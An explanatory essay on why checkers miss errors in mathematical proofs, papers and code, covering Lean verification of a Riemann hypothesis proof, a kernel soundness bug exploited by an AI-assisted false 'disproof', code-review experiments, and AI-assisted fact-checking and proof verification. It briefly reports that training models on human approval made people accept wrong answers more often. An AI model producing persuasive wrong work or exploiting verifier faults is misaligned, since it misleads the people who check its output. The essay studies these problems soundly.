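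People who formalise a proof usually repair it as they go. The company Math, Inc. used its AI system Gauss to turn a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into around 120,000 lines of Lean code. The company's systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. If nobody records the corrections, the finished code won't show how many errors were in the original. To work out the referees' miss rate, someone would need a list of every repair and of the errors the referees had caught before publication.

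The most likely explanation is that referees miss many errors in proofs, but most of those errors can be fixed. But when there is little reason to believe a result apart from its proof, an error in the proof is more likely to mean that the result is false.

### A proof that no referee had read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. An accompanying four-page note left out the argument because Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics.

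The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

People had checked the formal version of this statement before Alpöge's proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe their work on the zeta function and the hypothesis for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition gave it a value there that nobody had deliberately chosen. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and this arbitrary value alone would have made the formal hypothesis false. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and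 the current statement excludes s = 1 anyway.

The day after the release, Lean's users certified the proof in a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four conditions that Buzzard had published the week before:

- **The formal statement is correct.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors.
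- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second kernel also checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on and found no errors. The proof used no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

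Readers who don't trust the formal definition of the zeta function have another option. Andrew Sutherland of MIT used separately formalised theorems to connect the result to inequalities that don't mention the function's zeros, Fukui reports. One of these, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, can be written as

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ),

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to this being true for every positive whole number n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. Anyone can check the definitions in this inequality with school mathematics.

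Almost no one understood the proof when the community certified it. Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide on 22 November, but it relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove outright. Lean's users expressed full confidence within a day, whereas the Kepler referees were only 99% certain after years of work.

They could do this because the statement was short, already in Mathlib and written by people other than the proof's author. Ordinary papers seldom have these advantages. Their authors choose what to prove, and often define new objects to state it. After AnnalsChallenge, 157 of the 207 *Annals* papers still had no formal statement, and some would need definitions that aren't yet in Mathlib.

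### A fault in the kernel

Lean's kernel is a program too, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. skybrian quotes long parts of De Moura's post-mortem in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, produced with the help of AI. It exploited a fault in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested definitions. The kernel dropped any parameter that a definition never used, without checking it. Someone could therefore put nonsense there and prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Ordinary Lean code couldn't do this, because another part of Lean checks these parameters first, but users could send a definition straight to the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers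 produced a fix within an hour. De Moura stressed that the mistake was in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic.

Careful users also check their proofs with a second kernel written by other people. In slides from June, Lean (2026) had noted that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But Kumar's file also got past a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative, by exploiting an unrelated fault that had just been fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had adapted that part of the code from the original. Lean (2026) advised users who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean itself.

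Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that for many years people found very few faults of this kind, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to. He responded to the run of faults by writing con-leche, a checker formally proved never to accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof.

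Misformalisation is still far more common than kernel faults. Specialists formalised 11 of 50 statements incorrectly, whereas the kernel fault affected only proofs that exploited an unusual kind of definition.

### AI scans and authors' own corrections

Most papers don't have a formal proof, so researchers have also used AI models to look for errors in ordinary mathematical writing. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) scanned tens of thousands of preprints and reported errors in 3.6% of those in geometric topology, 9.6% in numerical analysis and 13.6% in the history of mathematics.

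These figures are close to useless as error rates, because no independent experts confirmed the errors. Suppose a share x of papers are faulty, and that the system flags a share d of the faulty papers and a share f of the sound ones. The share of all papers that it flags is then

dx + f(1 − x).

If the system never flags a sound paper and catches half of the faulty ones, flagging 9.6% means that 19.2% are faulty. If it wrongly flags 9.6% of sound papers, it would be expected to flag 9.6% even if no papers were faulty. Rivin's paper is also inconsistent, giving the error rate in category theory as 6.1% in some places and 0% in others, and the total number of papers as over 37,000 or over 65,000. It lists seven papers by Euler as containing errors, but for four of them the verdict was that the AI system's own answer was wrong too. Bianchi and colleagues' audit of machine-learning papers is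 much better evidence, because people checked a sample of the flags and confirmed 83% of the sample.

Another approach is to test checkers on errors that authors have corrected in their own papers. These errors arose naturally, and the people best placed to judge have acknowledged them. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics preprints with 109 such errors. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, missed about 40% of them even after eight attempts at each paper. It also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the corrections, but these weren't necessarily false alarms, since authors may not have noticed or disclosed every error.

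The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes a larger test, MathErrataBench. It contains 717 problems in 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, and draws mainly on corrections that authors made in later versions. GPT-6 Astra missed 22.6% of the problems but only 2 of the 47 serious ones. The other ten models missed 46% to 78% of all the problems. GPT-6 Astra had an advantage because it reported about 15 problems per paper, compared with two to seven for the others, and the test did not penalize false alarms.

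Every model missed the same 72 problems, although 57 of these were minor. If the eleven models had missed problems independently, each at its actual rate, the expected number missed by all of them would have been less than one. Some kinds of problem are evidently hard for every current model.

The models did worst on problems outside the formal mathematics. On average they found 50% of the problems in theorems, proofs and other formal results, but only 35% of the places where the surrounding text claimed more than the paper had shown. A proof assistant wouldn't catch these exaggerations, because it doesn't check how the author describes the theorem.

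## How length, scattered information and specialisation raise miss rates

Even if a checker's miss rate stays constant, a longer work is more likely to be left with an error. Experiments suggest that the miss rate also rises with length. The best of these experiments come from code review, the less formal successor to Fagan's inspections. Colleagues read a programmer's proposed change on screen, usually without a meeting, before it becomes part of the product.

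### Longer changes and less time per line

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 developers, nearly all professionals, to review three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The first change was small and had three faults. The other two were roughly ten times as large and had nine and ten faults, most of them planted. The developers had no time limit.

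The developers missed 41% of the faults in the small change and 65% of those in the large ones. The large changes might have had harder faults, so Baum and colleagues also compared faults of a single type, in which the programmer passes two inputs to a function in the wrong order. The developers missed the one such fault in the small change 24% of the time and the two in one of the large changes 65% of the time.

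Tiredness could explain this if reviewers find less per minute late in a session, but they also read the large changes much faster. They spent about 8.5 minutes on the small change and 25 minutes on each large one, which had ten times as much code, so each line got about 30% as much time.

A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose every minute spent on a passage gives the reader the same chance of spotting a fault they haven't yet seen there. A checker who normally misses a share m of the faults will then miss

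m^r

of them when spending only r times as long on each line. For the swapped inputs, 0.24^0.3 is 0.65, exactly the miss rate in the large change. The match is partly luck, since Baum and colleagues give the difference in size only as an order of magnitude. The model also does worse on the faults that didn't depend on distant parts of the code. It predicts that the miss rate for these would rise from 50% to 81%, but it only rose to 62%, though the large changes had different faults of this kind from the small one. Still, reading faster is enough to explain the result for the swapped inputs without any help from tiredness.

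Baum and colleagues varied the order of the two large changes, which allows a more direct test of tiredness. Developers found 3.0 faults on average in the second large review, compared with 3.7 in the first, but they spent 21 minutes on it instead of 30, so they found slightly more per minute. They also did no worse on the swapped inputs, finding 36% of them in the second large review and 34% in the first. Their ability to see faults doesn't seem to have declined during a session that typically lasted 84 minutes, though they stopped the second review sooner, perhaps because they were tired or bored. Only 50 of the 92 people who reviewed the small change finished the experiment, so those who tire most easily may have left.

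Professional reviewers also seem to have limited time, which they spread over whatever they have to read. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, analysed 340 reviews at a Lucent development centre in Nuremberg. The reviewers of a document or piece of code usually spent a combined two to eight hours preparing. For code, the correlation between size and preparation time was only 0.29 (on a logarithmic scale), so size accounted for about 8% of the variation in time. Preparation time predicted the number of faults found much better than size did. Reviewers must therefore have missed a larger share of the faults in longer pieces of code, unless those had hardly any more faults than shorter ones.

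Laitenberger and colleagues suspected fatigue because preparation time levelled off for large documents, even though the company didn't cap the number of reviewers. But they didn't measure fatigue, and they mention deadlines as another possible limit. A reviewer with only one free afternoon has no more time for 3,000 lines than for 500.

Anyone planning a review needs to know whether reviewers are tired or short of time. Tired reviewers need breaks, but breaks won't help if reviewers are short of time, and someone will have to pay for more hours of reading.

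### Reading speed

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs (371 and 246) by developers who reviewed their own work and kept records of it. After allowing for differences in the developers' ability, they found that slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects. Even at a recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, developers missed over a third of the defects in their designs and up to half of those in their code.

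Other data on speed are harder to interpret. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) compared NASA inspections that followed the agency's guideline on pages per hour with those that didn't. Inspections that followed it found an average of 13.8 defects, compared with 6.5 for the others. The difference came from inspections before 1995; in later ones, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1. In the older inspections, finding more defects may also have slowed teams down, because they had to stop and discuss them.

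NASA's inspectors, like Fagan's, had a two-hour limit on meetings. In the 36 meetings that exceeded it, they found more defects per page than in the shorter ones, but fewer per hour of work. They may have got tired, or they may have found the easy defects first and needed longer for each of the others.

*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, advises reviewing no more than 400 lines at once and no faster than 400 lines an hour. This widely repeated rule comes from a company that sells a code review tool. Conley reports the main evidence in a blog post. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per thousand lines than average in 87% of cases.

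Comparing review speed with faults found per thousand lines is misleading because the number of lines affects both measurements. Suppose every change contained five faults and every reviewer found all five in an hour. Reviewers of a 200-line change would work at 200 lines an hour and find 25 faults per thousand lines, while reviewers of a 1,000-line change would work at 1,000 lines an hour and find 5 per thousand. The faster reviewers would look five times worse even though nobody had missed a fault. Laitenberger and colleagues warn of the same problem in an earlier study.

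### The last file in the list

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) reports in slides on code review that more than half of reviews began with the first file shown, and that almost 40% of moves between files went to the next file in the list.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the order of files affects which faults people find. In the experiment, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five files of about 50 lines each. The first and last files each had a planted fault, and about half of the participants saw these two files swapped. One fault was in a discount rule that left out level 2, although the comments said customers at levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off. The other was a missing "break", the instruction that stops a Java program from running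 on into the next of several alternatives.

| Fault | Missed when its file came first | Missed when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 39% (22 of 56) | 64% (32 of 50) |
| Missing "break" | 48% (24 of 50) | 57% (32 of 56) |

Chance could easily explain the difference for the missing "break" but is less likely to explain the difference for the discount rule, although most participants said afterwards that the position of the fault had not affected them.

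Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes, about 71% as long. If reading time fell in the same proportion, the m^r formula predicts that the miss rate would rise from 39% to 51% for the discount rule and from 48% to 59% for the missing "break". Shorter reading time may therefore explain much of the effect of position, though a file can be on screen without anyone reading it.

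Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in 330,343 changes to 182 open-source projects. If the next change to a file was a bug fix, they took this as a sign that the reviewers had missed something. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The correlation with position was tiny (0.022). The measure is also poor, because the next bug fix may concern an older fault or a different part of the file, and it's hard to believe that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of these files.

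Their data on comments are more useful. Each additional file in a change reduced a given file's odds of getting any comment by 8.7%. Going from 5 files to 20 therefore cuts the odds to about a quarter, roughly as if reviewers divided a fixed amount of attention among the files. Large changes may also contain more trivial edits that need no comment.

One result from Rahman and colleagues seems to conflict with the experiment by Baum and colleagues. Later bug fixes were least common after changes to about ten files (35.1% for exactly ten), compared with more than 60% after changes to two or three files. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. That is possible, but developers may also make different kinds of changes when they edit two files than when they edit ten. The experiment is better evidence because the same people reviewed both small and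 large changes, and the experimenters knew which faults were there.

### Faults that lie between distant passages

Some errors are visible only when the reader compares distant parts of a work. For example, one page of a trial report may give the number of patients as 200 and another as 210. To be sure of finding every such error, a checker would have to compare every part with every other. A work with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950. At a minute per pair, checking 10 parts would take 45 minutes and checking 100 would take more than 80 hours. Errors that appear only when the checker compares three parts would take even longer to rule out, since 100 parts make 161,700 groups of three.

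No one checks a work by comparing every part with every other, and it is rarely necessary, because most parts have little to do with one another. If each part of a program depends on only three others, the number of pairs worth comparing grows in proportion to the program's length. Good programmers try to limit dependencies in this way. But a checker still has to know which parts are connected, and the connection the author overlooked is the most likely to be wrong.

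Dunsmore, Roper and Wood argued that scattered faults are more common in object-oriented programs, which divide the work among many small units, so that a single action may pass through several files. They developed a reading technique to help inspectors deal with these faults. According to Baum and colleagues, the technique made no significant difference to how many faults inspectors found, although a later experiment by other researchers found that it helped them work more efficiently.

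The swapped inputs that Baum and colleagues planted were scattered faults, because a reviewer reading a function call has to remember the order in which the function expects its inputs. In the small change, developers missed 24% of the scattered faults and 50% of the others. In the large changes, they missed 73% of the scattered faults and 62% of the others. Length seems to have raised the miss rate much more for scattered faults than for the others, though the experiment included only six scattered faults.

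Baum and colleagues also tested the working memory of 45 of the developers, meaning their ability to hold information in mind while using it, by asking them to remember a series of letters while doing sums. Those who scored higher tended to find more scattered faults (a correlation of 0.24) but no more of the other faults (−0.01). You would expect this if scattered faults are hard to find because developers have to remember one passage while reading another. But the correlation is weak, and the time developers spent reading was a better predictor (0.44).

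Readers can also fail to reach the second passage. Cooper (2010), in *Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections*, asked ten people, half of them professional developers, to list the lines of a small audio player that run when a user skips to the next track. The program had only 193 numbered lines, in seven files, and the participants had a diagram of the steps and no time limit. Some still found less than half of the relevant code, and on average half of the code they examined wasn't directly relevant. They sometimes missed code in another file because they overlooked the instruction that led to it. They weren't asked to look for faults, but they would have been unlikely to find any in the relevant code they missed.

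Medical papers have scattered faults too, including some of the discrepancies that readers missed in the stem-cell study.

### What isn't there

A reader who looks at a wrong formula may notice the error, but to notice a missing safety check, they have to think of what ought to be there and then search for it. Reading the text more slowly won't help if the idea never occurs to them. This may be why 97% of the missing descriptions of harms in trial reports were still missing after review, and why the seven planted errors that no AI reviewer caught in the psychology papers were all deletions.

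Omissions aren't always harder to find than other errors, though. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 53% of participants overlooked a missing "break" and 51% overlooked the faulty discount rule. The code listed shipping costs for several countries, and the earlier entries ended with a "break", so comparing them with the faulty entry showed what was missing.

A written description of what the work should do can help in the same way. In another experiment, Cooper gave 41 students four Java programs of 12 to 15 lines. Each program came with a specification and had two planted faults, and the students knew how many to look for. Four of the eight faults were missing code and the other four were incorrect code. Students missed 51% of the omissions and 49% of the incorrect code. Some omissions were much easier to find than others. Only 8 students overlooked a missing check that a number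 was within range, but 31 overlooked a missing check for empty fields.

These programs were short enough that students could compare every line with the specification. A referee looking for omissions in a 30-page paper has no specification to compare it with, and there is no limit to what could be missing.

A checklist can supply some of the expectations that checkers lack. Cooper's students had a two-question checklist for two of the four programs, and one of the questions pointed to a real fault. The other fault in each program wasn't on any checklist.

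| | Missed with a checklist | Missed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the checklist covered | 49% | 63% |
| Faults it didn't cover | 51% | 35% |

Altogether, the students found 82 faults with checklists and 83 without. The checklists changed which faults they found but not how many. Two thirds of the students believed the checklists had helped, but they couldn't know which faults they would have found without them.

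Other experiments have had better results. Porter and Votta's scenarios involved no such trade-off. The research magazine Horizons describes a later study of 70 people at the University of Zurich in which checklists made code review more efficient. A checklist's usefulness probably depends on how many of the actual errors it covers, which a journal or company can estimate only from the errors it already knows about.

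### Rare errors

Most experiments on checking use work that is full of errors. Cooper's programs had a fault every six or seven lines. Baum and colleagues added faults to code changes that originally had one or two, and a participant said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad." Outside experiments, a checker may read for hours without finding anything serious.

In a 2005 *Nature* study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The volunteers had apparently learned to give up sooner when tools were rare, because nearly all the pictures they gave up on contained none.

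People may also demand stronger evidence before they report something rare, with good reason. Suppose a checker suspects 70% of the passages that contain an error and 5% of those that don't. If half of the passages contain an error, 93% of the suspicions are right, but if only one in a hundred does, 12% are right. A checker who learns from experience will start to ignore such suspicions, including the correct ones.

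Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known diagnoses to the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same images in a test in which half showed cancer.

It is less clear that the effect of rarity carries over to reading. Searching a picture takes seconds and ends in a yes or no, and some of the misses in the laboratory are hasty button presses. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect disappeared in their task when people could correct their last answer. A referee has weeks to reconsider, and looks for many kinds of error instead of one. But a referee also has to decide when to stop looking, usually without learning what they missed.

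Packing many errors into a text could also make checkers look worse than they are, if they stop early. Baum and colleagues call for research on whether the unusual number of faults in such experiments distorts the results. The effect of rarity on reading remains a plausible guess until someone varies how common the errors are with the same readers and texts.

### Specialist knowledge

A checker who doesn't know the subject can't recognise many of its errors. This has been hard to demonstrate, partly because studies tend to measure years of experience rather than knowledge of the subject. In the file-order experiment, people with more years of programming, Java or code review were not significantly better at finding either fault. Baum and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24) between years as a professional developer and the number of faults found. Earlier experiments on security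 holes and spreadsheets gave similar results.

Years of experience are a poor measure of knowledge. Cooper notes that two people with equally long careers may have worked with different kinds of code, and so may recognise different faults. To test this, he showed students examples of some faults shortly before the experiment. They missed 51% of similar faults, compared with 61% for students who hadn't seen any examples, but this difference could be due to chance. Seeing two examples is also very different from working in a field for years.

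In his slides *Identifying the Fundamental Drivers of Inspection Costs and Benefits* (2010), Adam Porter concludes from the compiler trial at Lucent and related experiments that reviewers' expertise is the dominant factor. However, the trial didn't measure expertise, and its statistical model seems to record only whether two particular reviewers took part. The result suggests that it matters who reads the code, but that could be because those two were more knowledgeable, more careful or less busy than their colleagues.

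Most of these studies were also poorly suited to finding an effect of specialist knowledge, because the researchers chose material that all their participants could follow. Fregnan and colleagues wrote code that needed no background, and the BMJ's researchers avoided specialist topics. This made the experiments fairer but excluded the cases where specialist knowledge would matter most. The best hint that it matters is that Lucent's professional developers did worse than students on documents in a notation new to them.

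Specialisation also makes it harder to find a second reader. Suppose a paper combines three topics in a field of 2,000 researchers, and one researcher in ten knows each topic well. If knowing one topic doesn't make a researcher more likely to know the others, about two people can check the whole paper, and one of them may have written it. The other probably learned the subject from the same books and seminars, and may share the author's misconceptions.

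When there is only one qualified reader, nobody else can catch the errors that person misses, and the editor can't use capture–recapture to estimate how many there are.

An editor can instead give each part of the paper to a different specialist. But nobody is then responsible for comparing the parts, so a fault spread across several of them can get through even if each specialist checks their own part perfectly. A biologist may assume that the statistician has checked whether the statistical test suits the experiment, while the statistician assumes that the biologist described the experiment correctly. Very long proofs have the same problem.

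### Work that training has made persuasive

Checkers often find errors by following up unclear passages, so work that reads well throughout gives them fewer places to start. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training language models on human approval made people accept incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. This supports Bowkis and colleagues' fear about such training. The effect may differ in size for the stronger models and more experienced checkers of 2026.

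The evidence for these features varies a lot in quality, and much of it comes from software:

| Feature of the task | Strength of evidence that it raises miss rates | Field |
|---|---|---|
| More text to check | Good: a controlled experiment found a large effect, and industrial records fit it | Code review |
| Less time per line | Fairly good, though finding faults also slows readers down | Software inspection |
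| Tiredness during a session | Weak: people stop sooner but find no fewer faults per minute | Code review |
| Late position in the work | Moderate: clear for one of two planted faults | Code review |
| Scattered information | Moderate: strong reasons to expect it, but few faults tested | Code review, medicine |
| Missing content | Mixed: very high miss rates in papers, no difference in short programs | Medicine, psychology, software |
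| Rare errors | Strong for images, indirect for reading | Visual search, radiology |
| Subject outside the checker's knowledge | Weak: few studies measure subject knowledge | Software |
| Output trained on human approval | Moderate: large effects on two tasks in 2024 | AI |

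## What second reviewers, specific objections and AI assistance change

An overseer can have several people read the same work, or have AI systems raise objections for a person to judge. Both methods can greatly lower the miss rate, but mainly for errors that at least one of the readers can see.

### The arithmetic of panels

If three reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if there are 20% of errors that no reviewer can catch, and each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the rest, all three miss 20% + 80% × 0.125³, or about 20.2%. Each reviewer still catches 70% of all errors (0.8 × 0.875), so testing reviewers one at a time would not distinguish the two cases.

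| Reviewers | Miss rate if they are independent | Miss rate if 20% of errors are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

The reviewers with the shared blind spot also agree more. The second finds 87.5% of the errors the first found, compared with 70% for independent reviewers. An editor could easily take this agreement as a sign that the panel is reliable.

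Real panels probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Programs written separately fail together more often than they would by chance, and eleven AI reviewers all missed the same seven planted errors in psychology papers. Reviewers may also defer to each other. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study of fact-checking in which second readers from a slightly different speciality often went along with the first reader's verdict. This can increase agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

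A panel also needs a rule for combining its members' opinions. Suppose each of the three independent reviewers also objects to 10% of sound passages:

| Rule | Errors missed | Sound passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must object | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 65.7% | 0.1% |

To get the 2.7% miss rate, somebody has to look into every objection, including those to more than a quarter of the sound passages.

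Adding an AI system to a panel of human reviewers might make the reviewers less alike. In 2025 the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the people involved. Of the committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

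The same AI system caught 63.9% of 783 flaws that the researchers planted in other papers. It worked in stages, each looking for one kind of problem, and then wrote a single review. The stage for problems with a paper's significance caught 53% of the planted flaws of that kind, but the share fell to 45% in the final review because the system left out some that it had found.

### Specialists ruling on AI objections

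Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether AI objections help people find errors. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote research questions in their speciality, and AI systems answered them with long reports based on the literature. The students picked the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged about 40 claims in each.

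The 621 claims included 143 hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of them, for instance by swapping the findings of two studies or changing one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source supported, about one for every five unsupported claims rather than the planned one for every four. The specialists knew they had to pass a hidden test to receive their full pay.

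Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. They got 56 wrong, at most 23 of which could have been supported claims, so they missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, or 28% to 47%. This miss rate is more informative than comparing their score with the 84% that answering "unsupported" every time would have earned. That comparison makes the specialists look worse than they were, because the same answer would have been wrong for most of the ordinary claims, only 27% of which were unsupported.

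An AI checker then judged the same claims. When the two disagreed, the specialist read the AI's reasons and decided which was right. This raised the score to 80.4%. Two more rounds with stronger AI checkers raised it to 85.3% and then 90.9%. The often-quoted four rounds include the first one, which didn't use AI. By the end, only 13 test claims were still misjudged, so the miss rate for planted errors was at most 11%.

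The published percentages show what happened to the 143 test claims in the first round of objections:

| Specialist's first verdict | AI checker's verdict | Claims | Right after the specialist's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The AI checker alone was right about 104 claims and the specialists alone about 87, but together they got 115 right. The specialists accepted most of the correct objections and rejected most of the mistaken ones. If they had ruled correctly on every objection, the total would have been 127. The other 16 claims would still have been wrong, because the specialist and the AI checker had made the same error and so had no dispute to resolve.

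If the specialists and the AI checker had made their errors independently, they would both have been wrong on about 15 claims (56 × 39 / 143), almost exactly the actual number. This suggests that an AI checker can be a good second reader for a person. But the calculation combines planted errors with sound claims. If specialists mostly accepted planted errors while the AI checker mostly doubted sound claims, the total could match the figure for independent errors even if both had a strong tendency to miss the same planted errors.

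The gain over the later rounds probably came more from better objections than from better judgement, because the same specialists ruled throughout while the AI checkers got stronger. Huang and colleagues also had AI systems rule on each other's verdicts, and the results were similar whether the stronger system judged the weaker one or the weaker judged the stronger. They concluded that the available evidence mattered more than skill at weighing it.

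However, no group of specialists reread the claims without AI objections. Some of the gain may have come from taking a second look, which helped the code inspectors who searched alone twice, and from the specialists' growing familiarity with the reports. Familiarity may also partly explain why ruling on a disputed claim in the last round took about 30% as long as checking a claim had taken at the start.

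### Proposing errors and checking them one at a time

AI objections are much less useful if most of them are wrong. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), the best model tested found 21.1% of the known errors in a set of research papers, but only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. A reader would have had to go through about 16 objections to find each match.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tried to deal with this by separating the search for errors from the decision about whether they are real. Their system, OSVerify, is meant for cases where AI writes far more proofs than experts can read. It works as follows:

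1. **Split the proof.** An AI model divides the proof into two parts and then divides each part again, unless a part is too simple to split.
2. **Propose errors.** For the whole proof and for each part, the model lists possible errors and explains why each might ruin the result. It can see the full proof throughout.
3. **Validate each error.** In a separate run, a model receives the problem, the proof and one proposed error. It calls the error unreal, minor or substantial. The system repeats this 16 times and records how often the answer is "substantial".
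4. **Decide.** The proof's score is the highest that any of its proposed errors received. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system rejects the proof. A proof with no proposed errors scores zero and passes.

Nie and colleagues treat rejecting a valid proof as the worse mistake, because correct proofs of hard problems are rare. They set the threshold by first capping the share of valid proofs that the system may reject, then rejecting as many invalid ones as they can within that cap.

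They compared OSVerify with 16 votes by the same model on whether the whole proof was valid. They deliberately used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems beyond the checker's own ability. With the cap at 5%, these shares of the invalid proofs got through:

| Proofs | Invalid / valid | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify after training the validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 58 / 50 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
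| Hard2Verify, also competition-level | 163 / 37 | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research-level | 59 / 35 | 64% | 42% | 38% |

Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 didn't close the gap. The model rejected 41% of the invalid Putnam proofs with 16 votes and 40% with 64, because repeated votes by the same model tend to miss the same errors. Rejecting a proof if any of 16 votes went against it didn't work either, because this rule also rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs on the Putnam and FirstProof sets.

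The figures in the table somewhat overstate performance, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs they tested it on. They also ran a fairer test on the Putnam proofs, setting the threshold with 100 other valid solutions. At a 5% target, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no proofs.

Nie and colleagues also measured how much easier it is to judge a specific objection than a whole proof. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole research-level proofs, it rated a random invalid proof worse than a random valid one 68% of the time. When it judged proposed errors, it rated a random substantial error worse than a random minor or nonexistent one 90% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. This is decent evidence that a specific objection helps, but the two tasks used different items, and some of the nonexistent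 errors may have been easy to dismiss. In addition, another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which errors were substantial.

A validator can only judge the errors that the search proposes, so if the search turns up a real error in 85% of invalid proofs, even a perfect validator will let the other 15% through. This seems to have happened on Hard2Verify, where training the validator brought no improvement because the search was already the limiting factor.

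Passing OSVerify is also weak evidence that a proof is correct when few of the proofs being checked are correct. Suppose one in 20 research-level proofs is valid, and the system performs as it did on FirstProof-Eval. About 8.4 invalid proofs will reach the experts for every valid one, compared with 12.8 after voting. The experts will read about a third fewer proofs per valid one than after voting, but nearly nine in ten of the proofs they read will still be invalid.

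### Errors that earlier AI checks had missed

Nie and colleagues then ran OSVerify with stronger models on real research. It found non-trivial mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints they tried, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision, as most theorems have when people checked them by computer. Liu (2026) adds in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes.

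Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, also describes two manuscripts that other AI checks had cleared. One was an early draft of the proof in *On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026), which settles a 1971 conjecture that a certain constant attached to elliptic curves is always 1 or −1. Twelve rounds of checks with Anthropic and OpenAI models found no error in the draft. OSVerify found one that affected three places, and suggested fixes. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the GPT-6 Astra used in some of the failed checks, so its search method probably mattered more than the strength of the model.

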